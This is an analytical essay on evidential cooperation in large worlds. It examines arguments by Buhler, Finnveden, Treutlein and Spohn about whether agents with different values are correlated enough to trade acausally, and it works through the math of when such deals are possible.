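Without such a signal, Alice has to work out from general knowledge who her analogs are and what they want. Following ECL means pursuing a compromise between her values and theirs, so she needs some idea of what theirs are. Oesterheld raises the objection that people know so little about values elsewhere that ECL seems to have no particular implications for, say, mass surveillance or the death penalty. A critic might conclude that we should in practice consider only our own values. Oesterheld replies that there are at least some clues about which values are common among superrational agents and how to help them.

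Those clues concern superrational agents in general, meaning agents willing to cooperate with others whose decisions are entangled with theirs. Alice's compromise covers only her own analogs. To apply the clues to them, she must also assume that their values are roughly representative of those of all superrational agents. Buhler thinks that Oesterheld's paper relies on this assumption without stating it, and he argues against it in a second essay. He wrote the essay in June 2023 and published it later, noting that it may not reflect his present views and that it states its claims more strongly than he held them.

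### Why ECL needs the premise or a substitute

Buhler models ECL as a separate one-shot prisoner's dilemma between Alice and every other agent in the universe. Ideally, Alice would estimate how entangled her decision is with each agent's, decide whom to cooperate with, and build the compromise from those agents' values and bargaining power. She could then do without the premise, but nobody can do this for countless strangers, so she needs a shortcut that covers many agents at once.

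Representativeness is such a shortcut, and much depends on it. For example, suppose each superrational agent holds one of three sets of values, and the chance of being Alice's analog differs from one set to another.

| Values | Share of superrational agents | Chance that such an agent is Alice's analog | Share of Alice's analogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 94.1% |
| B | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 5.6% |
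| C | 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

If the chance were the same for everyone, the last column would match the first, and Alice would care mostly about B and C under a compromise weighted by numbers. With the chances in the table, the compromise is almost identical to her own values. Alice couldn't tell which case she is in even from a perfect survey of superrational agents.

One substitute is to define the cooperators by their intentions. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an online essay about norms among agents who can't interact, takes ECL's cooperators to be everyone who honestly tries to work out the right norms and follow them. On this view, exploiters exclude themselves, and Alice would need only a survey of the agents who remain. But she benefits only if their cooperation varies with hers, and an honest attempt to cooperate doesn't guarantee that.

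Alice also doesn't have to know her analogs' values for certain. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which introduces Treutlein's model, describes ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. Agents can bargain under uncertainty if they have probabilities, and the dispute is about where those probabilities could come from.

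### The argument from common origin

Buhler fully accepts that people should, in theory, engage in ECL, but argues that it gives them no reason to change what they do. For Alice to have such a reason, she must have a non-trivial number of analogs with different values. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common each is among her analogs, or at least derive useful rules of thumb. Finally, she must know of actions that serve the compromise better than pursuing her own values would. Buhler disputes her ability to find out what her analogs value, and says he hasn't thought carefully enough about the other two requirements to judge them.

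He grants Oesterheld's claim that we have some clues about the values of superrational agents. (Even these clues need care, because people with some values may be more likely to think about cooperation at all, for instance if others are working directly against their priorities.) He denies that the clues tell Alice about her analogs. They would do so only if whatever makes two agents entangled had little to do with whatever gives them their values. Buhler argues that the two are connected:

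1. *Origin premise.* If two agents are entangled, this is most likely because they share an origin, such as genes, experiences or architecture, and not because they developed separately and converged.
2. *Values premise.* An origin that makes two agents entangled probably also has a large influence on what they value.
3. *Conclusion.* The values of Alice's analogs are therefore not representative of those of superrational agents in general.

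Buhler credits Tobias Baumann with a similar argument in an online comment.

To support the origin premise, Buhler asks the reader to imagine that Alice has just had lunch and is about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of two opponents. One is Alice as she was before lunch. The other is a superrational agent picked at random from the universe, who shares no common origin with her. Most people would bet that the earlier Alice is more likely to be entangled with her. In Buhler's view, anyone who would make that bet endorses the premise.

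Buhler also compares entanglement with resemblance between animals. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, they probably have a common ancestor. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages come to resemble each other, happens much less often. He thinks unrelated agents would converge even more rarely on compatible decision theories, entangled ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence, because this is a far more specific coincidence than two species coming to look the same.

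The lunch example shows that an agent who shares Alice's origin is more likely to be her analog than a stranger is. It doesn't establish the origin premise, that an analog is likely to share her origin, because that also depends on how many agents of each kind exist. Suppose a near-copy has an even chance of being her analog and a stranger has one chance in a million. If there were ten million strangers for every near-copy, her unrelated analogs would outnumber the related ones by twenty to one, and the premise would be false even though the example holds. Buhler doesn't estimate any of these numbers.

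The phrase "shared origin" also needs interpreting, since agents in unreachable regions have no common ancestors or upbringing. If a distant planet contains someone exactly like Alice, her species evolved separately from ours, and a biologist would call the resemblance convergence. For distant agents, the origin premise therefore has to mean that analogs usually have *similar* origins, such as descent from similar apes on a similar planet.

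The comparison with animals is weaker on this reading. Common descent explains so much of the resemblance between animals on Earth because organisms copy their genes into their offspring, and nothing copies genes from one unreachable region to another. The relevant comparison is between a long history like ours happening again elsewhere and a different history leading to the same way of making a decision, both of which would be coincidences. Similar histories might still account for most entanglement, but the rarity of convergence among Earth's animals is little evidence that they do.

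Biology also gives some idea of when to expect convergence. Sharks and dolphins are only distantly related, but both have streamlined bodies because few other shapes work well for fast swimming. If few ways of thinking about cooperation work well, unrelated species might arrive at the same one, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they might arrive at the same decision theory. But an agent also has to estimate how strongly her choice is correlated with a stranger's, and experience corrects such estimates much less. Convergence is therefore more plausible for the decision theory than for the whole process that leads to a choice, which supports Buhler's claim that sharing a decision theory is not enough.

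### What the argument shows about analogs' values

Buhler calls the values premise obvious and uncontroversial and offers no evidence for it. The premise is hard to deny as a claim about broad tendencies, since a species' evolutionary history presumably influences both how its members reason and what they care about. But agents with a shared origin can still have different values. Humans share nearly all their genes, yet they disagree about whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

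So even if both premises are true, they imply only that the values of Alice's analogs differ from those of superrational agents picked at random, not that her analogs share her values. Her analogs might hold the whole range of values found among beings with a history like ours, in which case she would have trading partners and would know a fair amount about what they want.

Buhler's overall position is stronger, because he holds that we should assume a person's analogs either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. In the first case there is nothing to trade, and in the second, trade is impossible or takes a lot of resources. His position relies on the further claim that entanglement is fragile.

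### Fragility

Buhler describes how humans form beliefs as messy and unstable. If someone tells Alice a fact that ought to change her mind, her response may depend on her mood, her relationship with the speaker, and the speaker's status, appearance and voice. If two versions of Alice learn the same fact on different days and in different ways, Buhler thinks their resulting beliefs may well not be entangled, even though the two versions have almost everything in common.

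He uses himself as an example. On an ambitious day, he would start a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by assuming that he and the other player are not entangled. He would then list the conditions for entanglement, look for reasons to think that both players meet them, revise his credence, and calculate what to do. He has no definite method for revising his credence, so small, random influences could change the result. Conversations with another researcher, Sylvester Kollin, also strongly influenced his list of conditions, which might otherwise have been different. On a less ambitious day, he would decide that the search was not worth his time and defect. He concludes that even a slightly different past or future version of himself may not be his analog.

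These are plausible observations about how people think, but they have less to do with values than Buhler's position requires. A bad mood can break Alice's link with an agent who shares her values as easily as her link with one who doesn't. Suppose she would have 1,000 analogs with her values and 100 with other values if moods never interfered. If moods break nine out of ten links in both groups, 100 and 10 remain, so the proportion with other values hasn't changed.

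Accidents of this kind also don't make her analogs' values unpredictable. If the accidents have nothing to do with values, they work like a lottery. Nobody can predict which agents will win, but with enough entrants, the winners' values will be in roughly the same proportions as the entrants'. Buhler refers to butterfly effects, in which tiny causes have large, unforeseeable results. These effects make it hopeless to identify individual analogs, but ECL requires only the proportions of their values. Those proportions would be unpredictable only if the accidents favoured some values over others in ways that nobody could foresee. That may happen, but the examples of mood and presentation don't show it.

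Buhler's simplifying assumption that entanglement is all or nothing also makes small disturbances look more destructive than they are. Suppose Alice and a near-copy always reach the same underlying judgement, which is equally likely to be for or against cooperating, and each one's mood independently reverses her final choice one time in five. If Alice can't tell whether this has happened to her, x is 0.68 and y is 0.32. This link is too weak to justify cooperating in Hofstadter's game, where cooperating would be worth 2.04 and defecting 2.28. But the difference between x and y, 0.36, is far more than the 0.01 or so that Oesterheld's trade over suffering and art requires.

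### A weaker premise, and a default

A defender of ECL can concede that most of Alice's analogs share her values and apply the representativeness premise only to the others, assuming that her analogs *with different values* are roughly representative of superrational agents. Alice can then estimate how many of these there are relative to the analogs who share her values. She would give most of the weight to her own values and divide the rest according to what superrational agents generally want.

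Buhler thinks this version fails too. An analog with different values must still have followed one of the few narrow paths that lead to entanglement with Alice, and he would be very surprised if agents with every other set of values were equally likely to follow those paths. In the table above, holders of B outnumber holders of C by two to one among superrational agents, but by twenty to one among Alice's analogs. He also knows of no method that could account for butterfly effects when estimating how many analogs have different values.

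He admits his case against the weaker premise relies on intuition. He defends it by saying that his conditions for entanglement inform his intuitions, and that people who disagreed with him in private always seemed to assume superrationality was more or less enough for entanglement. If so, their disagreement shouldn't count for much, but that doesn't show his own estimate is right. He believes the burden of proof lies with anyone who asserts representativeness.

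Whether he is right depends on how one should reason from ignorance. Suppose Alice is sure that links are ten times as common in one of groups B and C as in the other, but has no idea which one. If links are more common in B, then B accounts for 95 per cent of her analogs in the two groups. If they are more common in C, B accounts for 17 per cent. The average is 56 per cent, not far from B's 67 per cent share of the two groups, so an unknown bias needn't make the survey useless to her.

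This reply requires Alice to have precise probabilities for matters about which she knows almost nothing. DiGiovanni thinks uncritically accepting precise Bayesianism, which demands such probabilities, is a much more serious mistake than those he sees in writing about acausal trade. Buhler now sees in his essay the beginnings of his later worries about cluelessness, which means having no good basis for judging whether an action will do more good than harm. Someone who shares these worries would think that averaging over the two possibilities only hides how little Alice knows.

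Alice could also give up on representativeness and try to trace the paths by which an agent might become entangled with her, then predict the values each path would produce. Buhler finds it even wilder to assume she could do this. She would need extremely accurate simulations that take a lot of computing power, and she would learn only about her own analogs. He thinks a rough attempt would probably leave her worse off, partly because there are many more ways to serve goals that none of her analogs have than goals that some of them have. Gloor had already questioned whether humans could get the details right enough to gain anything. Buhler also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspected in 2021 that any such efforts based on our present understanding would look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them proved correct.

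Buhler therefore recommends a default he calls the "no-big-deal prior". Alice should assume that she best serves the compromise by doing what she would have done if she had never heard of ECL. He thinks she should abandon this assumption only if there is solid evidence against it, which he doubts anyone will find.

The default has two quite different justifications. If nearly all her analogs share her values, it follows directly, because the compromise is then nearly the same as what she already wants. If their values are merely hard to predict, it depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that helping costs Alice 1 unit, as in Oesterheld's trade, and that well-aimed help is worth 100 units to those who receive it. Let e be her credence in the link and h the chance that help goes to values that some analog actually holds. Agents who reason as she does will presumably aim about as well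 as she does, so she can expect 100*eh* units in return, and helping is worthwhile if

*eh* > 1/100.

A 20 per cent credence in the link and a 10 per cent chance of aiming well would be enough, provided that misdirected help does no harm. The default is harder to defend for favours that require little sacrifice than for the decision Buhler mainly has in mind, whether someone like Alice should switch from a career reducing suffering to other work.

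### Values as part of the decision

Buhler considers his essay superseded by DiGiovanni's, which he says makes the same case better. DiGiovanni asks whether ECL is "action-guiding", meaning whether it gives anyone a reason to act differently. He doubts that it does for humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably doesn't for advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making under which his suspicion about shared values is plausible. He later wrote that his scepticism "basically holds up", though he thinks other topics deserve more attention.

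Even without Buhler's origin premise, scepticism has some support if agents consult their values when they decide, since that alone might make entanglement depend on values. The following example, which is not DiGiovanni's model, shows how. Suppose an agent cooperates only if she reaches two favourable judgements. The first is about the general argument for ECL and doesn't depend on her values. The second is about her own cause, for instance whether its needs are so urgent that she can't spare anything for others. Everyone reaches the same general judgement, which is favourable with probability 1/2. Agents with the same values also reach the same judgement about their cause, while agents with different values judge theirs independently, each with probability v of a favourable result.

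With an agent who shares her values, Alice's link is complete, so x is 1 and y is 0. With an agent who doesn't, x is v, because her cooperating shows that the general judgement was favourable and leaves only the other agent's cause in doubt. If she defects, the general judgement may still have been favourable, and y works out at v(1 − v)/(2 − v). The strength of the link is therefore

x − y = v/(2 − v).

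This is about 0.82 if v is 0.9, 0.33 if v is 0.5, and 0.05 if v is 0.1. The link between agents with different values is nearly complete when they are mainly unsure about the general argument, and weak when their own causes usually keep them from cooperating.

The timing of the decision also matters. Suppose Alice has already accepted the general argument and is now considering only whether her own cause can spare the effort. As in the tickle defence, x and y then both equal v for an agent with different values, so her link with that agent disappears. Her link with agents who share her values is still complete. Someone who became convinced of ECL years ago and is now choosing a career may be in this position.

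The example assumes that people with the same values think alike about their cause, which is often false. But it shows that the two sides would have to settle which steps in an agent's reasoning depend on her values and which are still undecided when she chooses.

### Two humans with different ethics

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden asks how much ECL should lead us to care about the values of other humans, evolved aliens and AI systems. His discussion provides test cases for the argument that entanglement follows shared origin and values. He describes the discussion as speculative and has little confidence in any particular claim.

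Among humans, he concentrates on two groups of longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future. "Upside-focused" longtermists mainly want to create a lot of positive value, while "downside-focused" longtermists mainly want to make bad outcomes less likely, typically by reducing suffering. People in both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, so there is some empirical support for entanglement between them, which the other pairs lack.

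Suppose an upside-focused person helps downside-focused values. Her choice may be evidence that distant downside-focused people are helping upside-focused values, which is what she hopes for. It may also be evidence that distant upside-focused people are doing what she does. Finnveden asks how strong the first kind of evidence is compared with the second. If the two are equally strong, he thinks both groups should be about as willing to help each other's values as their own.

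One argument that entanglement is equally strong across groups with different values is that the case for ECL is much the same whichever values a person holds, so her response to it should tell her as much about people with other values as about people who share hers. Finnveden also describes mirror-image situations, in which a supporter of faction A can either struggle against faction B for influence or work on something that both factions value. A supporter of B on some distant planet probably faces the same choice with the roles reversed. If the supporter of A works on what both value, that is evidence that the supporter of B will too.

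However, Alice has seen what other people do, so she already knows a good deal about how readily people in general act on arguments like these. Her own decision may add little to that knowledge. It may mostly be evidence about agents who are especially similar to her and in especially similar situations, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. DiGiovanni suspects something similar.

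Finnveden's overall impression is that his choices are somewhat, but not hugely, weaker evidence about people with different values than about people who share his. He estimates that they provide at least 10 per cent as much evidence, and infers that he should care at least 10 per cent as much about the other group's values as about his own. He bases the estimate on his sense of the arguments, not on measurement.

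Buhler's argument from common origin does little to weaken the case for cooperation between these two people. They have the same kind of origin, which on his account makes entanglement more likely, yet they have different values. Their values are also unusually easy to discover. Finnveden points out that we know minds very like ours can come to hold these values, and that an upside-focused person can serve downside-focused values by supporting the people who hold them or taking their advice. She doesn't have to simulate anyone, though she does have to assume that the two groups exist in comparable numbers elsewhere. Finnveden allows for adjusting the weights if one group seems to be under-represented on Earth. A more serious objection is that values may be part of the decision itself.

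### A human and an evolved alien

The argument from common origin is strongest for an alien with a separate evolutionary history. Such an alien may not form beliefs in a way that a human would recognise, even if both have concluded that EDT is correct. Finnveden thinks that evolved aliens probably resemble us more than misaligned AI systems do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face. He still discounts the aliens' values to the extent that the aliens correlate with us less than civilisations with our own values do. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random alien values more than half as much priority as ours.

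We know much less about what aliens want. Finnveden falls back on basic guesses, such as that aliens would want access to more space and would prefer cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. These guesses partly answer Buhler, because they concern things almost any agent would find useful, so Alice doesn't need to know which aliens are her analogs. But she can learn much less from them than from a human who disagrees with her.

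Finnveden's discussion of suffering shows how much the answer depends on the strength of the correlation. Some people have a complicated, distinctively human idea of a good future but a simple objection to suffering. Many more aliens might share the objection than the idea. He measures a person's influence through each concern as the number of agents who share it, weighted by their power, times their average correlation with her. If ten times as many agents share her view of suffering but they correlate with her half as strongly, the value of work on suffering relative to work on her ideal future rises fivefold.

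The numbers are illustrative, and different ones can reverse the result. If the additional agents are so unlike Alice that the average correlation is twenty times weaker, work on suffering becomes half as valuable. A representativeness premise would avoid this problem by assuming that the correlation is equal for everyone. Without it, Alice needs to know how quickly correlation falls as agents become less like her, and neither Buhler's comparison with animals nor Finnveden's intuition provides a figure.

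### A human and an AI system

Finnveden focuses on misaligned AI systems, whose values are very different from what the species that built them intended. He doesn't count a distant species' aligned AI systems separately, because they would share that species' values. He thinks a human's decision is less likely to be evidence about a distant misaligned AI than about a distant alien, because the AI's mind and the situations it faces are probably less like ours. He is unsure whether ECL gives us any reason to care about the values of such systems. Some of them may also not care about distant regions or not be sympathetic to ECL, in which case they wouldn't take part in the trade.

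This pair fits Buhler's origin premise but gives some reason to doubt his values premise. His examples of a shared origin include a shared architecture, which a human and an AI system lack. But an AI system's makers might pass on much of their way of reasoning but fail to pass on their values, since misalignment is by definition a failure to pass on values and need not involve a failure to pass on anything else. Some agents might therefore decide as their makers do despite having very different values. It is harder to say whether these agents would be analogs of a human on Earth, since their makers would also have to reason like humans.

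Even such a link might have little practical use. Finnveden suggests that humans could serve the values of distant misaligned systems by influencing what their own AI systems would want if alignment failed, but he finds it very difficult to tell which changes would be good or bad. So this pair also has trouble meeting Buhler's requirement that Alice know which actions would serve the compromise.

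## How strong the link across values must be

ECL could still work even if, as DiGiovanni suspects, agents correlate mainly with those who share their values. Agents with different values can trade despite a weaker link if each side can do a lot for the other while giving up little. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out how weak the link can be before no deal benefits both sides.

### A deal between two agents

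Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. They choose without seeing each other's choice. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the deal is that Alice pays and Bob sends t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t. Both expect to gain if t is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

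To generalise this, let

- cAB be how much Alice thinks her following the deal raises the probability that Bob follows it (the difference x − y from earlier sections), and cBA be the same quantity from Bob's side;
- lA be what Alice loses by doing her part, and gB what Bob gains from it;
- lB be what Bob loses by doing his part, and gA what Alice gains from it.

Alice benefits if cAB × gA > lA, and Bob benefits if cBA × gB > lB. Now let Bob scale his part up or down by a factor k, which multiplies both his loss and Alice's gain. A deal exists if some k satisfies both

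k × cAB × gA / lA > 1 and cBA × gB / (k × lB) > 1.

If both ratios exceed 1, so does their product, and k cancels out of the product. A deal therefore requires

(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (lA × lB) > 1.

This condition is also sufficient. If the product exceeds 1, Bob can choose the k that makes the two ratios equal. Each is then the square root of a number above 1, so both exceed 1. The same holds if Alice can adjust instead. In the dollar example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25.

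Agents with unequal stakes can make a trade worthwhile for both by adjusting how much each helps. In the earlier example, Alice stood to gain 100 and Bob only 3, so he had no reason to help at a 20 per cent credence in the link. If Alice doubles her help, she gives up 2 and he gets 6. At the same credence, he then expects to gain 1.2 for the 1 he gives up, and she expects to gain 20 for her 2.

Finnveden calls gB/lA Alice's leverage at helping Bob, meaning how much she adds to his values for each unit she gives up. Alice and Bob can use the condition to check whether a deal exists without agreeing on how to convert her units into his, because gA and lA are both in her units and gB and lB are both in his.

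### Two large groups

In Finnveden's main example, Alice values only paperclips. In her world a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so she can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up. Bob, in an unreachable region, values only staples. Both products cost $6 there, so he can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. The product of their leverages is 6. If each thinks that following a deal raises the other's probability of following it by 0.1, no deal is possible, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than the required 1.

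Now suppose that the universe contains a huge number of paperclip maximisers in Alice's position (group A) and a huge number of staple maximisers in Bob's (group B). Alice's decision is also evidence about the rest of A, but the correlation is imperfect. If she follows the deal, the probability that each of them follows it rises by 0.2. The same is true within B.

This changes what she loses by cooperating. The paperclips she gives up in her own region hardly matter among so many. Most of her loss comes from the other members of A who cooperate if she does, because each of them also makes fewer of the paperclips she wants. She gains from the members of B who cooperate.

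Let nA and nB be the numbers in each group, and let cAA and cBB be the correlations within them. If Alice follows the deal, she expects nA × cAA more members of A to follow it, each at a cost of lA, and nB × cAB more members of B, each bringing a benefit of gA. She should follow it if

nB × cAB × gA > nA × cAA × lA.

For Bob, the condition is

nA × cBA × gB > nB × cBB × lB.

Multiplying the two conditions together puts nA × nB on both sides, so the group sizes cancel. If one side can adjust its contribution, a deal exists when

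(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (cAA × cBB × lA × lB) > 1.

In the example, this is (0.1 × 0.1 × 6) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large and each member of A gives up one paperclip to make six staples, each member of B must make more than two but fewer than three paperclips. A would lose from the deal if they made fewer than two, and B would lose if they made more than three. Unequal group sizes change the terms of the deal but not whether one is possible. If A had ten times as many members as B, each member of B would have to make between 20 and 30 paperclips for each one that a member of A gave up.

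The groups don't have to be very large for this to work. Finnveden notes that the formula also holds for small groups if cAA is an average that includes Alice herself, whose influence over her own choice is 1. With the example's correlations and groups of equal size, a deal becomes possible once each group has 18 members.

### Weak links and biased links

The table shows what happens to the paperclip deal when the correlations change. A deal exists only where the figure exceeds 1.

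| Correlation across values | Correlation within values | One pair alone | Two large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

Halving only the correlation across values destroys the deal between the groups, but halving both correlations leaves it exactly as good as before, because the losses and gains from cooperating shrink together.

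*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that moods and other accidents easily break entanglement. If accidents break links between agents who share values as often as links between agents who don't, they don't affect whether large groups can trade. DiGiovanni's worry is more damaging to ECL because it concerns the ratio between the correlations within and across values.

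Each side's leverage is the number of units it can add to the other's values for every unit it gives up. When the two sides are in symmetrical positions, each side's leverage must exceed the correlation within values divided by the correlation across them. If the link across values is half as strong as the link within them, leverage must exceed 2, and if it is a tenth as strong, leverage must exceed 10. Finnveden roughly guessed that the link across values is at least a tenth as strong for humans with different ethical views, so leverage of a little over 10 would be enough for them if he is right.

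In Oesterheld's trade between an agent who cares about suffering and one who cares about art, each side has a leverage of 100. When only two agents trade, each needs a credence of 1 per cent in her link with the other. A trade between two large groups of such agents would work as long as the link across values was more than 1 per cent as strong as the link between agents who share values. In large groups, then, an agent's credence in links across values matters only relative to her credence in links to agents who share her values.

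An agent might have more influence over agents with different values than over those who share its own. Finnveden imagines a human who follows EDT and thinks that hardly any other humans do, but that many AI systems will. Suppose she puts her influence on the average AI system at 0.1 and on the average human at 0.02, a ratio of 5. The AI systems would also doubt that they can influence humans, since so few humans follow EDT. If they put their influence on humans at 0.02 and on each other at 0.5, their ratio is 0.04, and the product of the two ratios is 0.2. Finnveden is fairly convinced that this product is below 1 in all reasonable situations, but he hasn't worked out what agents' beliefs would have to be like to guarantee it. If he is right, groups that can trade must have a leverage product greater than 1.

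### What the condition assumes

The calculation assumes that all members of a group are in exactly the same situation, with the same opportunities, the same sacrifices to make and the same estimates of the correlations. This must also be common knowledge, so that each agent can do the calculation and expect the others to get the same answer. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a good deal of variation and uncertainty, though he expects fair deals to be harder to find. Agents in different regions can't check these figures with each other. If Alice thinks the right term is three paperclips per member of B and Bob thinks it is two, each may follow what they take to be the deal and still leave the other worse off.

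Agents must also be able to adjust their contributions. If every member of A could only give up one paperclip for six staples, and every member of B could only give up one staple for one paperclip, the formula would still give 1.5. But with equal groups, Alice would expect 0.1 paperclips from B for every 0.2 that A gave up, so she would refuse.

Finnveden compares following a particular deal with pursuing one's own values. Real agents could look for other deals, including ones that leave some groups out, and they have to settle which deal to follow. The condition shows only that there is some deal that both groups would prefer to none.

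### How the gains shrink

Treutlein reaches a closely related condition by starting from agents' beliefs about who else exists. In his model each agent has a type, which covers both her values and her circumstances. He writes p(t' | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to any one other agent's being of type t'. If there are n agents, the expected value for an agent of type t is

what she produces for herself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t' | t) × u(t', t),

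where u(t', t) is what an agent of type t' produces for type t, and the sum runs over all types. When n is large, her own contribution is negligible. With two types, A and B, a compromise that everyone follows is then good for A if

p(B | A) × gA > p(A | A) × lA.

Here the probabilities take the place of the group sizes and correlations in Finnveden's version. If everybody has the same beliefs about how common the types are, the probabilities cancel when we multiply A's condition by B's, and any leverage product above 1 permits a deal. If the members of each type instead think that three-quarters of all agents are of their own type, the leverage product must exceed 9. Treutlein says that such differences in belief could hinder trade. They needn't involve a mistake, because agents who treat their own existence as evidence may rationally conclude that agents like themselves are common, as Finnveden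 points out.

Treutlein allows for agents who may not be cooperators by multiplying each type's probability by the chance that an agent of that type is a cooperator. Suppose Alice thinks half of all agents share her values, and that 20 per cent of the agents who share them and 10 per cent of the rest are cooperators. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.05, and in a large universe only their ratio matters. She should therefore act as she would if everyone were a cooperator and two-thirds of agents shared her values. When agents who share her values are more likely to be cooperators, the effect is the same as if she thought other values were rarer.

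This lets us ask how much a trade is worth, as well as whether one exists. Treutlein considers two types with equal resources and divides the gains by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that gives both types the same gain when their positions are symmetrical. The table applies his formulas to several levels of belief. Each gain is a percentage of what a type would expect if everyone pursued only their own values. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

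| Probability that another cooperator has the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 33% | 12% | 45% |
| 20% | 3% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If the two types are equally common, the 33 per cent row corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between agents with different values and 0.2 between agents with the same values. The 20 per cent row corresponds to correlations of 0.05 and 0.2.

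With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability that the other type exists, once that probability is small. Treutlein follows Stuart Armstrong in calling this a "double decrease". When Alice thinks the other type is less likely to exist, she expects less benefit from its help. The other type thinks the same about hers, so it also gives less. At a probability of 50 per cent, each type spends half its resources on the other's values, but at 10 per cent only about 1.2 per cent.

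Logarithmic returns slow the decline, because even a small share of a large budget produces most of the available value. A tenth of a billion units produces eight-ninths as much value as the whole billion. At a probability of 10 per cent, each type still gives the other a tenth of its resources. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that securing a compromise matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it.

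These results are less stark than the all-or-nothing result in the paperclip example, where returns are constant. With square-root returns, an agent loses almost nothing by giving away its first units, so some mutually beneficial deal exists however weak the link across values is. But the gain may be very small. A gain of 0.6 per cent may well not justify the effort of working out what distant agents want, whereas a gain of 9 per cent might. How much a biased link matters therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, which is an empirical question about the values involved.

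### Cooperation as an equilibrium

These calculations take the correlations as given, as do the dependency equilibria that Treutlein uses to model the choices themselves. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, explains that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He changed his mind because he thought that no correct theory of rationality could require players to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even in a long but finite series of games.

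Spohn's test is that any action a player might take must be best for her given what it implies about the other's choice. An example with Hofstadter's payoffs shows how mutual cooperation can meet this test. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that Alice and Bob both cooperate and a 0.01 probability that both defect. Alice gets 3 if she cooperates, because Bob is then certain to cooperate too, and 1 if she defects, because he is then certain to defect. Cooperating remains better as the probability of defection shrinks towards zero. In the limit, both are certain to cooperate, and each still believes that defecting would have meant that the other defected.

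Suppose instead that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting. If Alice defects, Bob still cooperates with probability 0.99, so defecting is worth 4.96 to her and cooperating only 2.97. As the chance of defection shrinks, we again approach certain mutual cooperation, but defecting always has the higher expected value. Treutlein's converse result, Proposition 41, excludes this kind of case, leaving only mutual defection when choices are independent. The two cases approach the same behaviour and differ only in what each player believes the other would do, given their own defection.

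Spohn finds many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. In his version of the game, a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. For every probability m from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability m and expects a payoff of 1 + m. When m is strictly between 0 and 1, the other player's probability of cooperating is exactly 0.5 higher if one cooperates than if one defects. Cooperating and defecting are then equally good, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. So the definition allows any amount of cooperation, provided the players hold beliefs that make it worthwhile.

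Even a perfect link between agents with different values doesn't justify cooperation that leaves them worse off. In one of Treutlein's examples, every agent is equally likely to be of either type, and agents of the same type always act alike. An agent can produce 2 units for each type, or 3 for her own and none for the other. With one other agent, cooperating is worth at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so no belief about the link between the types makes cooperation worthwhile. With ten others, universal cooperation is worth 22 to each agent and universal defection 18, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. An agent who cooperates always loses 1 unit from her own production, but this loss matters less when more agents are involved.

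Spohn considers the objection that dependency equilibria are "causal nonsense". In an ordinary game the players' choices don't affect each other, but in a dependency equilibrium Ann's choice seems to depend on Bob's and his on hers, which would be a causal loop. Spohn replies that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. Each player's act results from their beliefs, desires and intentions, and the two players' mental states may have a common cause. On his account, players are free to maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or to break it and defect.

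That reply suits two people with a shared history better than two agents in unreachable regions, whose link would have to be purely logical or have only an abstract common cause. Spohn's proposal still has an advantage over the simpler argument that people in the same situation will act alike. That argument is hard to apply when the players' situations differ, but dependency equilibria don't require symmetry, so they suit agents with different values and opportunities. Spohn also considers the simpler argument too quick, partly because it is consistent with both players defecting as well.

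But the agents do need to share a belief about how everyone's choices are related. Treutlein considers this assumption too restrictive unless something produces the shared belief, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating each other, and ECL has neither. He explicitly sets aside what the dependencies are and how anyone could tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. He also doubts that an agent can always settle her beliefs about the other's choice before making her own. To estimate what a similar agent would do, she has to consider how it reasons about her, and her own commitments may affect the answer. His model shows that agents who believe they are linked can consistently cooperate, but it gives no reason to think that a human and an alien are linked or would agree about whether they are.

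### Whether a vast universe makes up for rare links

Oesterheld responded to the worry that entanglement is rare by arguing that a vast universe still contains plenty of correlated agents. This answer works if the rarity affects everyone equally. If both correlations in the paperclip example were a million times weaker, a deal would require about 22 million agents in each group instead of 18, which is a modest number in a universe as large as ECL assumes.

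Having more agents doesn't compensate for a weaker link between agents with different values. Suppose a billion agents share Alice's values and a billion have other values. Her cooperating raises the probability of cooperation by 1 percentage point for each agent who shares her values and by 0.1 points for each of the others. She can then expect ten million more cooperators on her own side and one million more on the other. If each cooperator on her side loses her values 1 unit and each on the other side gains them 5, she loses ten million units and gains five million. In a universe a thousand times larger, she would lose ten billion and gain five billion, so cooperating would still be a net loss.

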